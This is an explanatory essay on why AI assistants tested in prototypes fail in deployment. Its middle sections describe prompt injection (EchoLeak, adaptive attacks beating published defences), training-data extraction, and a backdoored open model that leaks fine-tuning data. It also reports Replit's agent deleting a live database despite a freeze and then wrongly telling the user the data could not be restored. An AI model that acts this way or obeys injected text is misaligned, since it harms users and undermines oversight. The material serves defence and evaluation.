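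In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented users with more than 100 personal attributes each, then gave models tasks for which some attributes were necessary and others inappropriate to share. After one task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the attributes it should have withheld. After 40 tasks the share was 9.6%, and when the researchers ran each prompt five times it reached 25.1%. The model is no longer new and the users were fictional, so the exact percentages may not apply to a current product. The growth matters more for a prototype, because a demonstration with a new account and a single task would have shown almost none of these leaks.

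One customer's records can also reach another through a fault outside the model. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced this to a bug in a software library that reused connections to a temporary data store (*March 20 ChatGPT outage*, 2023). If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next user's request could receive it. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

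One colleague testing an assistant alone would never see that failure, however many conversations the test set contained, because it requires two people to use the system at nearly the same time and one of them to cancel. A shop with 50,000 conversations a month will have many such moments.

### Sharing features

Users sometimes publish their own data because they misunderstand a setting. In 2025, people who created a link to share a ChatGPT conversation could tick a box to make it "discoverable". Some apparently did not realise that this let strangers find it through a search engine. Stokel-Walker (2025), in *Google is indexing ChatGPT conversations*, reported that a search turned up nearly 4,500 conversations, some with intimate details about health and relationships. OpenAI removed the option within a day or so, and its security chief said it gave people too many opportunities to share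 things by accident.

The feature worked as designed, and testers who knew what "discoverable" meant would have found no fault with it. The shop's voucher that cancels the right to a refund presents the same difficulty.

Removing the option did not delete copies already made. Obsidian Security's *Incident Watch* describes how one researcher got a list of shared conversations from the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, then downloaded them with basic command-line tools. The links came from Grok, Copilot, Claude, Mistral and Qwen as well as ChatGPT. If the refund assistant offers to create transcript links, the shop should assume that some will end up in public archives, and it should probably require a login to view the transcripts.

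### How a model can reproduce its training text

The shop might also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the shop's own examples, such as the clerks' past replies. If those replies contain Ana's address, the model may learn the address as well as the clerks' tone.

Training adjusts a model so that it gives a higher probability to each next token in the training text. The probability of reproducing a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

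P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose Ana's address is 12 tokens long. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.3, it will produce the full address about once in two million attempts. If training has raised each probability to 0.99, it will produce the full address 89% of the time when something in the conversation prompts it to start. Researchers call this memorisation. The model stores the address only as numbers that make those tokens likely in that order, so a developer can't look up a copy and delete it.

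Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced a way to measure it in *The Secret Sharer*. They hid a random number in the training text, then ranked every possible number of that form by how probable the trained model found it. They defined exposure as

exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the hidden number)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the model assigns the hidden number the highest probability of them all, the exposure is about 30. If the hidden number ranks in the middle, as expected from a model that had learned nothing about it, the exposure is 1. The researchers also recovered some real credit card and social security numbers from a model they had trained on a company's emails.

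In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues studied GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages. They generated 600,000 passages, used statistical signs of memorisation to select 1,800, and confirmed that 604 were copies of training text. Some contained people's names and contact details. The researchers were searching for the worst cases, so the 604 copies don't indicate how often an ordinary user would see copied text. Later work by some of the same researchers found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and the length of the prompt that precedes it.

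*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that training chatbots to answer questions instead of continuing text had mostly hidden the data they had memorised. For a time, this training had seemed to largely solve the memorisation problem. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever, it eventually stopped and sometimes produced training text. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 of queries. A team that tested the same chatbot with normal questions would have concluded that it had memorised almost nothing.

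Fine-tuning can make matters worse by teaching the model new private text, especially if that text repeats. In *Assessing and Mitigating Data Memorization Risks in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) found that models leaked between 0% and 5% of sensitive data before fine-tuning on repeated copies of it and 60% to 75% afterwards. The models were small and the repetition was deliberate, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. But repetition is common in customer records. A regular customer's address may appear in a hundred emails, once in every quoted reply.

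Fine-tuning can also bring out text that the model learned earlier. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned several commercial models to expand plot summaries into full prose. The models then reproduced up to 85% to 90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Unlike famous books, Ana's address does not appear many times on the web, so this percentage is a poor guide to the risk that a model will reveal it. But the study does show that a supplier's test results for the original model may not hold after fine-tuning.

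A team that fine-tunes an open-source model on real data can expose that data to the model's publisher. In an experiment described in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a model with a hidden behaviour that survived later fine-tuning. When they sent it a certain instruction, it output as much as 76.3% of the 5,000 customer-style queries used to fine-tune it. The attack requires a dishonest publisher, and the paper does not report a real theft.

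The shop can avoid most of this by removing customer details from the examples before training on them. The assistant needs to learn how clerks apply the refund policy, and it can look up Ana's address when needed. The shop can also delete Ana's database record if she asks, but removing her details from a trained model may require retraining it.

### When the data changes instead of escaping

Customers need a database to keep their records correct as well as secret. Security engineers call the first requirement integrity. An assistant that can write to the database can damage records without revealing any of them.

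In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs from instructions in English. Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but on the ninth day it deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,100 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

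Language models cause failures like this because a prompt instruction makes an action less likely but, unlike a database permission, cannot block it. The agent was also developing the application in the same database that held the live records, so an action that would have been harmless in a prototype destroyed real work. Many software teams had kept development and live databases separate for decades. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of the two, along with a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

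Incorrect edits are harder to notice than deletions. If the refund assistant handled one order in each of the shop's 50,000 monthly conversations and put the wrong address on one order in 2,000, it would damage 25 records a month. The shop might not find out until parcels went missing. Restoring last week's backup would fix those addresses but also erase a week of correct changes.

### Ordinary faults and faults peculiar to AI

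MITRE distinguishes insecure software around AI products from attacks that exploit how the AI itself works. It puts a Japanese hotel chain's hackable room cameras in the first group. Its examples of the second include a face-recognition system from which researchers reconstructed images of people in the training data. Memorisation also belongs in the second group, as does data theft through instructions hidden in text that an assistant reads.

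Like the hotel camera case, most of the incidents here could have happened to a company with no language model. They involved an open storage folder, a password of "123456", a reused connection and an intruder on a server. The Copilot error was a broken permission check, but the check was needed only because there was an AI assistant. Replit's deletion and the leak at Together AI combined ordinary and AI-specific failures. At Together AI, an AI agent made a mistake that human programmers have made for years.

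Lovable is a service that builds web applications from a description in English. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reported a scan of 1,645 applications made with it, of which 170, about one in ten, let outsiders read data they should not have been able to see. Their databases lacked proper rules about which user may read which row, the same fault as a lookup tool that does not check who owns an order. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor, but the fault is easy to confirm, and Palmer gave the total number of applications scanned, so readers can work out how common it was among them.

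Ordinary misconfiguration therefore looks much more common than failures specific to AI, and it is also easier to fix. A developer could test the refund assistant's lookup tool with two accounts in a few minutes. The comparison is probably somewhat unfair, though, because outsiders can find ordinary faults more easily. Anyone can scan the internet for open storage. If the assistant once gives Ana's address to a stranger, the evidence is one sentence in one of 50,000 conversations, and the stranger may not report it.

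## Why do attackers break systems that passed their tests?

A test set estimates how often a system fails, but an attacker needs only one input that makes it fail. Anyone who finds such an input can reuse it and share it. A system with an excellent test score can therefore be easy to break, and its developers can hardly tell this from the score.

### Average failure and worst failure

The overall failure rate weights each type of request by how common it is. An attacker looks for the type with the highest failure rate and sends only that. This type may be so rare in ordinary use that testers seldom see it.

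Suppose a false story about a courier persuades the refund assistant to pay 30% of the time, but only one ordinary conversation in 100,000 resembles it. With 50,000 conversations a month, the shop would see such a conversation about once every two months and wrongly pay out about twice a year. The story adds three in a million to the average failure rate, so even 30,000 test conversations drawn at random from live traffic would have less than a one in ten chance of revealing the problem. An attacker who discovers the story and tells it in 1,000 conversations would collect about 300 refunds, or $12,000 at $40 each.

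Engineers call an input like this adversarial, meaning that somebody chose it to make the system fail or to serve their own ends.

### What repeated attempts do

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try of an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. With 3,000 tries, the chance is 95%. By the same calculation, known as the rule of three, the shop would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence.

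At two minutes each, a thousand tries would take one person more than 30 hours. A program can make them overnight, and 50 people who share their results need only 20 tries each.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Repeating one kind of attack usually succeeds less often than the formula predicts, because some targets don't have the weakness. If the payment software cannot refund more than the order's price, a thousand requests for a larger refund will all fail.

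Adaptive attackers, who change their approach based on the system's responses, can do much better. If the assistant refuses a refund because the delivery date is missing, the attacker knows to supply one next time. Suppose the first try has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each refusal to raise that chance by 1%, to 1.01 in 1,000 on the second try and so on. After 300 tries, the chance of at least one success is 85%, compared with 26% for someone who learns nothing. The attacker can also practise on another product that uses the same language model, so the shop will see only the last few attempts.

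The one-in-1,000 figure also applies only while an attacker is searching for a wording that works. Once they find one, it may work most of the time, for them and for anyone who reads about it.

### How attackers took over Instagram accounts

In March 2026, Meta launched High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool that helped people locked out of Instagram recover their accounts. Attackers began using it to hijack accounts less than a month later, according to Pixel Envy's *Meta Says A.I.-assisted Account Hijackings Began in April*. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* reports that they asked the assistant to link their own email address to somebody else's account, which let them reset the password. The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force.

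In a breach notice filed in Maine, Meta said the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. Meta notified 20,225 people. The attackers could access their direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, according to This Week in Security. SecurityWeek describes them as potentially affected, so the attackers may have controlled somewhat fewer accounts. Meta disabled the chatbot, cancelled the reset links and made affected users change their passwords, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20000 accounts*.

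The discovery came on 31 May, the day the method became widely known. Word spread through several Telegram channels that the assistant would add a new email address to an existing account, and a group of pro-Iran hackers posted a video of it, according to Krebs on Security (2026). It is unclear how many of the takeovers happened before then. They would also have been hard to spot in ordinary statistics, because each one ended with a successful password reset, which is what the tool was for.

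Press accounts and Meta differ on what failed. Gizmodo wrote that hackers "tricked" the chatbot into helping them. Government Technology's *How many Instagram accounts were hacked using an AI support bot?* reports that Meta, in its notice, blamed "a bug in a separate code path" that kept the system from properly checking whether the email address belonged to the account. If Meta is right, the fault was in ordinary software around the chatbot.

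The two explanations point to different gaps in testing. If attackers talked the chatbot out of its rules, Meta needed people to spend time arguing with it, and they might still have missed the argument that worked. If the software never made the check, a single test would probably have been enough, because the attack would have succeeded nearly every time. Meta could have requested a reset on one test account using an email address that belonged to another. But any number of honest requests could still have missed the fault, because people who are locked out give their own address.

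The published evidence fits Meta's explanation better. SecurityWeek reports that attackers succeeded "simply by asking", so they hardly needed to trick the assistant. The testing looks no better under this explanation, because proving that a person owns an account is the main difficulty in account recovery, and the missing test would have taken little effort. The words "separate code path" also suggest that Meta's other recovery routes did make the check. If so, the AI assistant let strangers bypass a protection that already worked.

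### Tay

A company can also prepare for abuse but miss the kind that attackers use. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote. Within a day, users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, wrote in a company blog post that the developers had tested Tay under a variety of conditions and prepared for many types of abuse, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

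Before it released Tay, Microsoft had far more experience with real people than most teams have before a release, because its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users, according to Lee. That experience gave the company good reason to be confident about how an ordinary user would treat a chatbot. But a small group acting together attacked Tay, and an average over millions of friendly conversations gives little idea of what such a group will try.

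Tay is too old to be good evidence of how a current model would respond. Its developers' mistake is still easy to make, because a team's list of abuses to test for includes only those its members have thought of.

### Instructions hidden in data

The people who attacked Tay and the Meta assistant typed their requests themselves, but an attacker using prompt injection often needs no direct access to the system. In this attack, the system reads text, such as an email or a web page, and treats it as an instruction. For example, the refund assistant might read an email that a customer has forwarded from the courier, and that email could contain a sentence made to look like an order from the shop to approve the refund.

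David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. People usually compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can change what the command does by typing SQL. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text only as data, even if it contains SQL.

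A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the customer's message and the courier's email all arrive as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers can put labels around the email to mark it as data, and can train the model to give the shop's instructions priority. Both make the model less likely to follow an instruction in the email. But the labels are tokens too, and an attacker can imitate them. The priority is only a tendency learned from examples, and an unusual enough email may overcome it.

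In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate. The recruiter may never see them, because the software reads all the text in the file, including text that isn't visible on the page.

An attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model explains that the same email, sent to a thousand inboxes, can affect every agent that summarises it. Agents that can both read private data and take actions for the user are the most exposed.

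EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, showed how this could become data theft. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, its search could add the email to the prompt alongside confidential company documents. The hidden instructions could then make Copilot put some of that confidential text in a web address, which the employee's software opened without a click, sending the text to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

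The later Copilot error with labelled emails showed users text from their own folders. EchoLeak could have sent text from an employee's documents to a stranger. The employee was allowed to read those documents, so a permission check on the search results would have passed all of them.

### Defences that worked until someone attacked them

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its developer's rules). The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker gets the intended result. Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

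The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of attacks that had worked on earlier models, or automatic attacks that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that adapted to each defence. A program proposes attack texts, scores how close each one comes to succeeding, and modifies the best ones for the next round. The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

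Two of the defences change only the prompt. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. Attacks from a standard list succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. A third defence trains the model on examples of attacks, and the attack success rate against it rose from 2% to 96%.

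Filters that scan text for signs of an attack did slightly better. The program beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful attack texts looked like routine office messages, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

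Keeping the defence secret helped only a little. One defence runs the model a second time with a different task and checks whether it takes the same actions, which would suggest that the actions came from the text it had read. The attack program beat this defence 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with that information.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the tests of filters, access to the filter's confidence scores. They tested whether each defence could be broken, but did not measure how much it would cost a real criminal to break it. Until somebody published a working attack, a defence that takes a day of expensive computing to defeat might protect the refund shop quite well, because few thieves would spend that much on a $40 refund.

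People are also still good at breaking these systems. On a selected set of tasks, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human contestant succeeded on every task. One contestant working alone would have done worse, but a public system faces many attackers.

### The 2025 competition on agents

A larger contest shows that a low average can hide a complete failure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 language models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, each with a rule for the agent and a harmful goal for the attacker, such as getting another patient's medical records.

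The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded just over 62,000 times, or about 3.4%. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of harmful behaviour the contest targeted, so a shop that learned its assistant resisted more than 96% of attacks might feel safer than it was.

Attacks hidden in data that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed straight into the chat. A team that tests only what users type would therefore miss the more effective kind of attack.

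To measure what happens when attackers share attacks, the researchers then tried 4,700 of the best ones on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of behaviours, and with ten attempts, most models did so for nearly all of them. These rates are much higher than 3.4% largely because the researchers kept only attacks that had worked, as a criminal would.

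Attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too, so an attacker can develop an attack on a hard target and reuse it on easier ones. More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on ability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

### Attack success rates in 2026

The models from that contest are now old, and some newer ones resist known attacks far better. Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, has since built a test from 1,804 attacks that people submitted to its public competitions. According to Anthropic's system card, published on 1 September 2026, the chance that an attacker would succeed against Claude Fable 5.1 in a given scenario was 0.1% on one try, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the other developers' models,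 at 9.2% within fifteen tries, and most were between 24% and 53%.

A success rate that looks tolerable for one attempt can become a better than even chance when an attacker keeps trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test in which an attacker got through an earlier Claude model's defenses 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. Repetition helped less than that, evidently because some scenarios resisted nearly everything.

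These tests use attacks that people wrote earlier, often against other models. Anthropic also had its models tested with Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through practice. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, in which the agent reads a hidden instruction while working on a program. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios:

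| Model | Earlier attacker, successful attempts | Earlier attacker, scenarios broken | Stronger attacker, successful attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 with added safeguard | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

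The added safeguard is a set of probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The other rows show the models without the probes.

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% because the attacker had improved. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the system and the attacker, and it can go out of date even if the system stays the same. Opus 5 also looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but was easier to break with the stronger one.

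The probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters in both tests of Fable 5.1. They did much less to reduce the number of scenarios that the stronger attacker broke at least once, which was still 36 of 40. The share of successful attempts is the more useful figure for a shop that loses $40 to each successful attack, but the share of broken scenarios matters more if one success can expose the whole customer database.

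When one of Anthropic's filters detects a request to Fable 5.1 that might involve hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came from Opus 4.8's answers, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Testing Fable 5.1 without the filter might have produced an attack success rate near zero, but customers never use the model without the filter. The two models had almost the same rate on Gray Swan's fixed list of attacks, at 0.06% for Opus 4.8 and 0.07% for Fable 5.1.

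Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen, an attacker succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts and 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's system card. With safeguards, the second figure was still 57.1%. In the September tests of screen use, two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, in two of 14 scenarios. The attackers may not have been equally strong, but the difference is large enough to suggest real progress.

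The browsing results look even better, but calling browser-based prompt injection solved seems premature given what the stronger version of Shade did to Opus 5 in coding. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats as a possible solution. In a similar test in the September card, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true success rate of almost 3%, and the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. Anthropic's testers had developed those attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and then reused them.

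Anthropic considers its coding tests harsher than real life. Shade trains on the same scenarios it will attack and gets 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target works and risks detection with every failure. This argument is reasonable for an agent inside a company's own network. It is weaker for the refund assistant, because anyone can talk to it for as long as they like, although the shop could at least notice an account that repeatedly asks for refunds.

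Teams should not assume that upgrading to a newer model improves their protection against attacks. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised the system card of an earlier pair of models for reporting weaker resistance to prompt injection under a reassuring headline. The analysis also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

Jailbreaks also still work. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 of them against GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

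### Can anyone remove prompt injection?

David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection. Developers use filters, labels and special training to try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't make one. David C therefore warns buyers about any product marketed as stopping the attack. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

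The falling success rates are consistent with this view. A model that follows one hidden instruction in 1,000 is far better than one that follows one in five, but an attacker can still keep trying. The parameterised query made retrying useless because it removed the weakness itself, and nobody has shown that the equivalent weakness in a language model can be removed. The record of the twelve defences is also a reason to be careful with any near-zero rate measured with a fixed list of attacks.

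A more hopeful reply is that a system can be safe even if its model isn't. David C cites 2025 work by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, on containing attacks through system design. Their system plans its actions from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside text. A hidden instruction in an email may then corrupt a summary of that email, but it cannot add a step such as forwarding the inbox to a stranger. David C recommends the same general approach and repeats the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more power than that person has. For the shop, this would mean least privilege and checks outside the model.

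The two positions are closer than they sound, since one is about the model and the other about the system around it. They differ mainly in how much useful work an agent can still do under such limits. An agent that isn't allowed to act on anything it reads in an email is safe from hostile emails, but many people want an agent to deal with their email. Where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests a language model may be the wrong tool.

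Containment solves only part of the problem for the refund assistant. The shop can make sure that no message gets the assistant to open another customer's record or refund more than an order cost. But the assistant still has to decide whether to give a refund based partly on what the customer writes. Restricting it to the customer's own permissions would prevent it from issuing refunds at all. If the shop lets it issue them, some people will find stories that persuade it, as they do with human clerks. A clerk who hears the same story ten times in a week may become suspicious, but the assistant will judge each conversation separately unless somebody has built a way for it to compare them.

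## How do people misjudge what an AI system can do?

A team that knew which requests its assistant handled badly could test those first and send the worst of them to a clerk. Nobody can test every request, so the team has to guess the assistant's weaknesses from the conversations it has seen. Several experiments suggest that people who watch an AI system succeed misjudge where else it will succeed, largely because they reason about it as they would about a person. If a new clerk handles a complicated complaint well, a manager can fairly assume that the clerk can also read a delivery date, but a language model that handles the same complaint well may still misread the date.

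Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, and most of the models are now old, so the results may not fully apply to professional teams.

### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people generalising about language models in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked online participants how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how a model had answered another, and then asked again about the first. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

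For most random pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change anyone's mind about whether it would get the other right, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change was likely. Some of the changes were mistakes. In one pair, the model Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position a footballer called Claire was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would correctly answer a nearly identical question about her teammate Alice, but it got that question wrong.

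The researchers then trained a small language model on the survey answers to estimate what people would believe about other pairs of questions, and compared those estimates with the actual answers of eight models. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and rises with people's estimated confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. The weight on wrong answers depends on how serious a mistake would be. A wrong answer counts as much as a right one for someone who uses a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, but 99 times as much for someone who insists on 99% confidence.

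GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models (0.569) with equal weights but lowest (0.379) at the 99% threshold, where the much weaker Alpaca scored highest (0.392).

A more capable model can do worse in use because people decide which requests to give it based on what they believe it can do. Suppose the refund shop is choosing between two models that handle ordinary requests equally well. The older one gets every gift-card request wrong. A colleague tries three, sees three failures, and the shop sends all gift-card customers to a clerk. The newer one gets 80% of gift-card requests right, so there is about an even chance that all three tries succeed. If they do, the shop lets the assistant handle all 1,500 gift-card conversations a month, and 300 of them go wrong. The shop would have avoided those failures with the older model because a clerk would have handled the conversations.

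The measured gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is tiny, though, and it comes from estimated beliefs about 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the ranking is weak evidence. The low scores are more informative. Someone who gave the model a 50% chance on every question would score 0.5 at any threshold, but at the 99% threshold all eight models scored below 0.4. Nearly all of that score comes from questions the model got wrong, and GPT-4's 0.379 implies that people gave it a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right. They had seen only one earlier answer, so they couldn't be expected to predict very well, but they could have been less confident.

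People also seem to learn more from an AI system's mistakes than from its successes. Vafa and colleagues estimate that a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's belief about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. Developers usually fix each visible mistake in a prototype before the next demonstration. This improves the assistant, but colleagues who come to later demonstrations see few of the errors that would have made them cautious.

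### Projecting human difficulty onto a machine

People tend to expect AI to struggle with the same problems humans do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong, then gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. It did worse than people on the problems people found easy.

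Participants earned money for predicting how either a random person or ChatGPT would do on a problem. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who had failed the problem, they lowered their prediction by about 6.5 percentage points for a person and about 3 for ChatGPT. The right adjustment for ChatGPT was zero, so they tended to overrate it on problems that were easy for people and underrate it on hard ones. They also wrongly raised their expectations more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and lowered them more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one.

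This error could easily affect which cases developers test. The shop's developers might write a dozen conversations about a partly refunded order with a discount code and two delivery addresses, see the assistant get them all right, and decide that simple requests hardly need testing. That would be reasonable for a human clerk, but an assistant that can do the arithmetic on the difficult order may still pick the wrong one when a customer has bought two kettles.

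Seeing more results does not always correct the belief. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had people decide 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and told them after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants eventually used it for everything, and 55% chose the best policy. When it was presented as a plain "black box", 15% used it for everything and 73% chose the best policy. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages are rough estimates. Most companies give a customer-service assistant a name and a friendly manner, and the people who build it are exposed to these features too.

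A person who is good at one thing is often good at related things, and people seem to apply this rule to AI even more strongly than to other people. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12 questions, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI partners that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners.

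Workers who received no feedback thought the AI had outscored them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and that the other person had outscored them by only 0.8. Those who saw the true scores after every set adjusted quickly at first, but after 16 sets they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person. They noticed that their partner was better at some topics than others, but they expected skill in one topic to go with skill in the others far more for an AI than for a person. The real pattern was similar for both. A worker who made this mistake would underrate the AI on its best topic and overrate it on its worst. At the shop, someone who has watched the assistant handle returns for a month might be too quick to let it handle warranty claims.

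The same habits can also make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions and usually gives useful answers. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more like mistakes a person would make. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more natural mistake than advice on baby food. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. The parents apparently took strange mistakes as a sign that the chatbot makes more mistakes, which isn't necessarily true.

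### Projecting one's own choices

When a request has no agreed right answer, like the one about the dented kettle, a colleague predicting the assistant's choice may assume it will choose as they would.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) studied this with 300 Americans in January 2025. Participants made nine choices about small sums of money, such as how much to bet on a gamble or give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf in the same situations, and earned a bonus for coming within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice.

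In every situation, the average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned towards their own choices, so generous people expected a more generous chatbot. A separate group of 300 who predicted other people's choices leaned towards their own about as strongly, but their predictions were far more accurate. Participants who had used AI more did not predict GPT-4o's choices noticeably better.

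Gambles and gifts differ from a refund policy, which a developer can at least write down. But a written policy still contains words like "reasonable" and "damaged". The colleague who wrote them knows what they meant by them, and may not think to test whether the assistant applies them the same way.

### Haphazard tests

People's beliefs about a system affect which tests they write, and the results then affect their beliefs. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched people without AI expertise design a chatbot by writing its instructions in English. The participants tested haphazardly and generalised from single results. They tended to treat a problem as solved if a new instruction worked once, and to abandon the instruction if it failed once.

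People usually instruct each other this way. Someone who tells a new clerk to ask for the order number, and sees the clerk do it, has no reason to check forty more times. A language model may ignore the instruction in the next conversation, or follow it but get worse at something else. The shop's 200 conversations are a large improvement on trying things once, but the people who wrote them still chose what to include based on their own beliefs.

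Professional developers presumably test more systematically than these participants did. But their work also encourages quick trials, because they can change an instruction and see the effect within seconds, while a full test set takes longer to run and may need someone to mark the answers.

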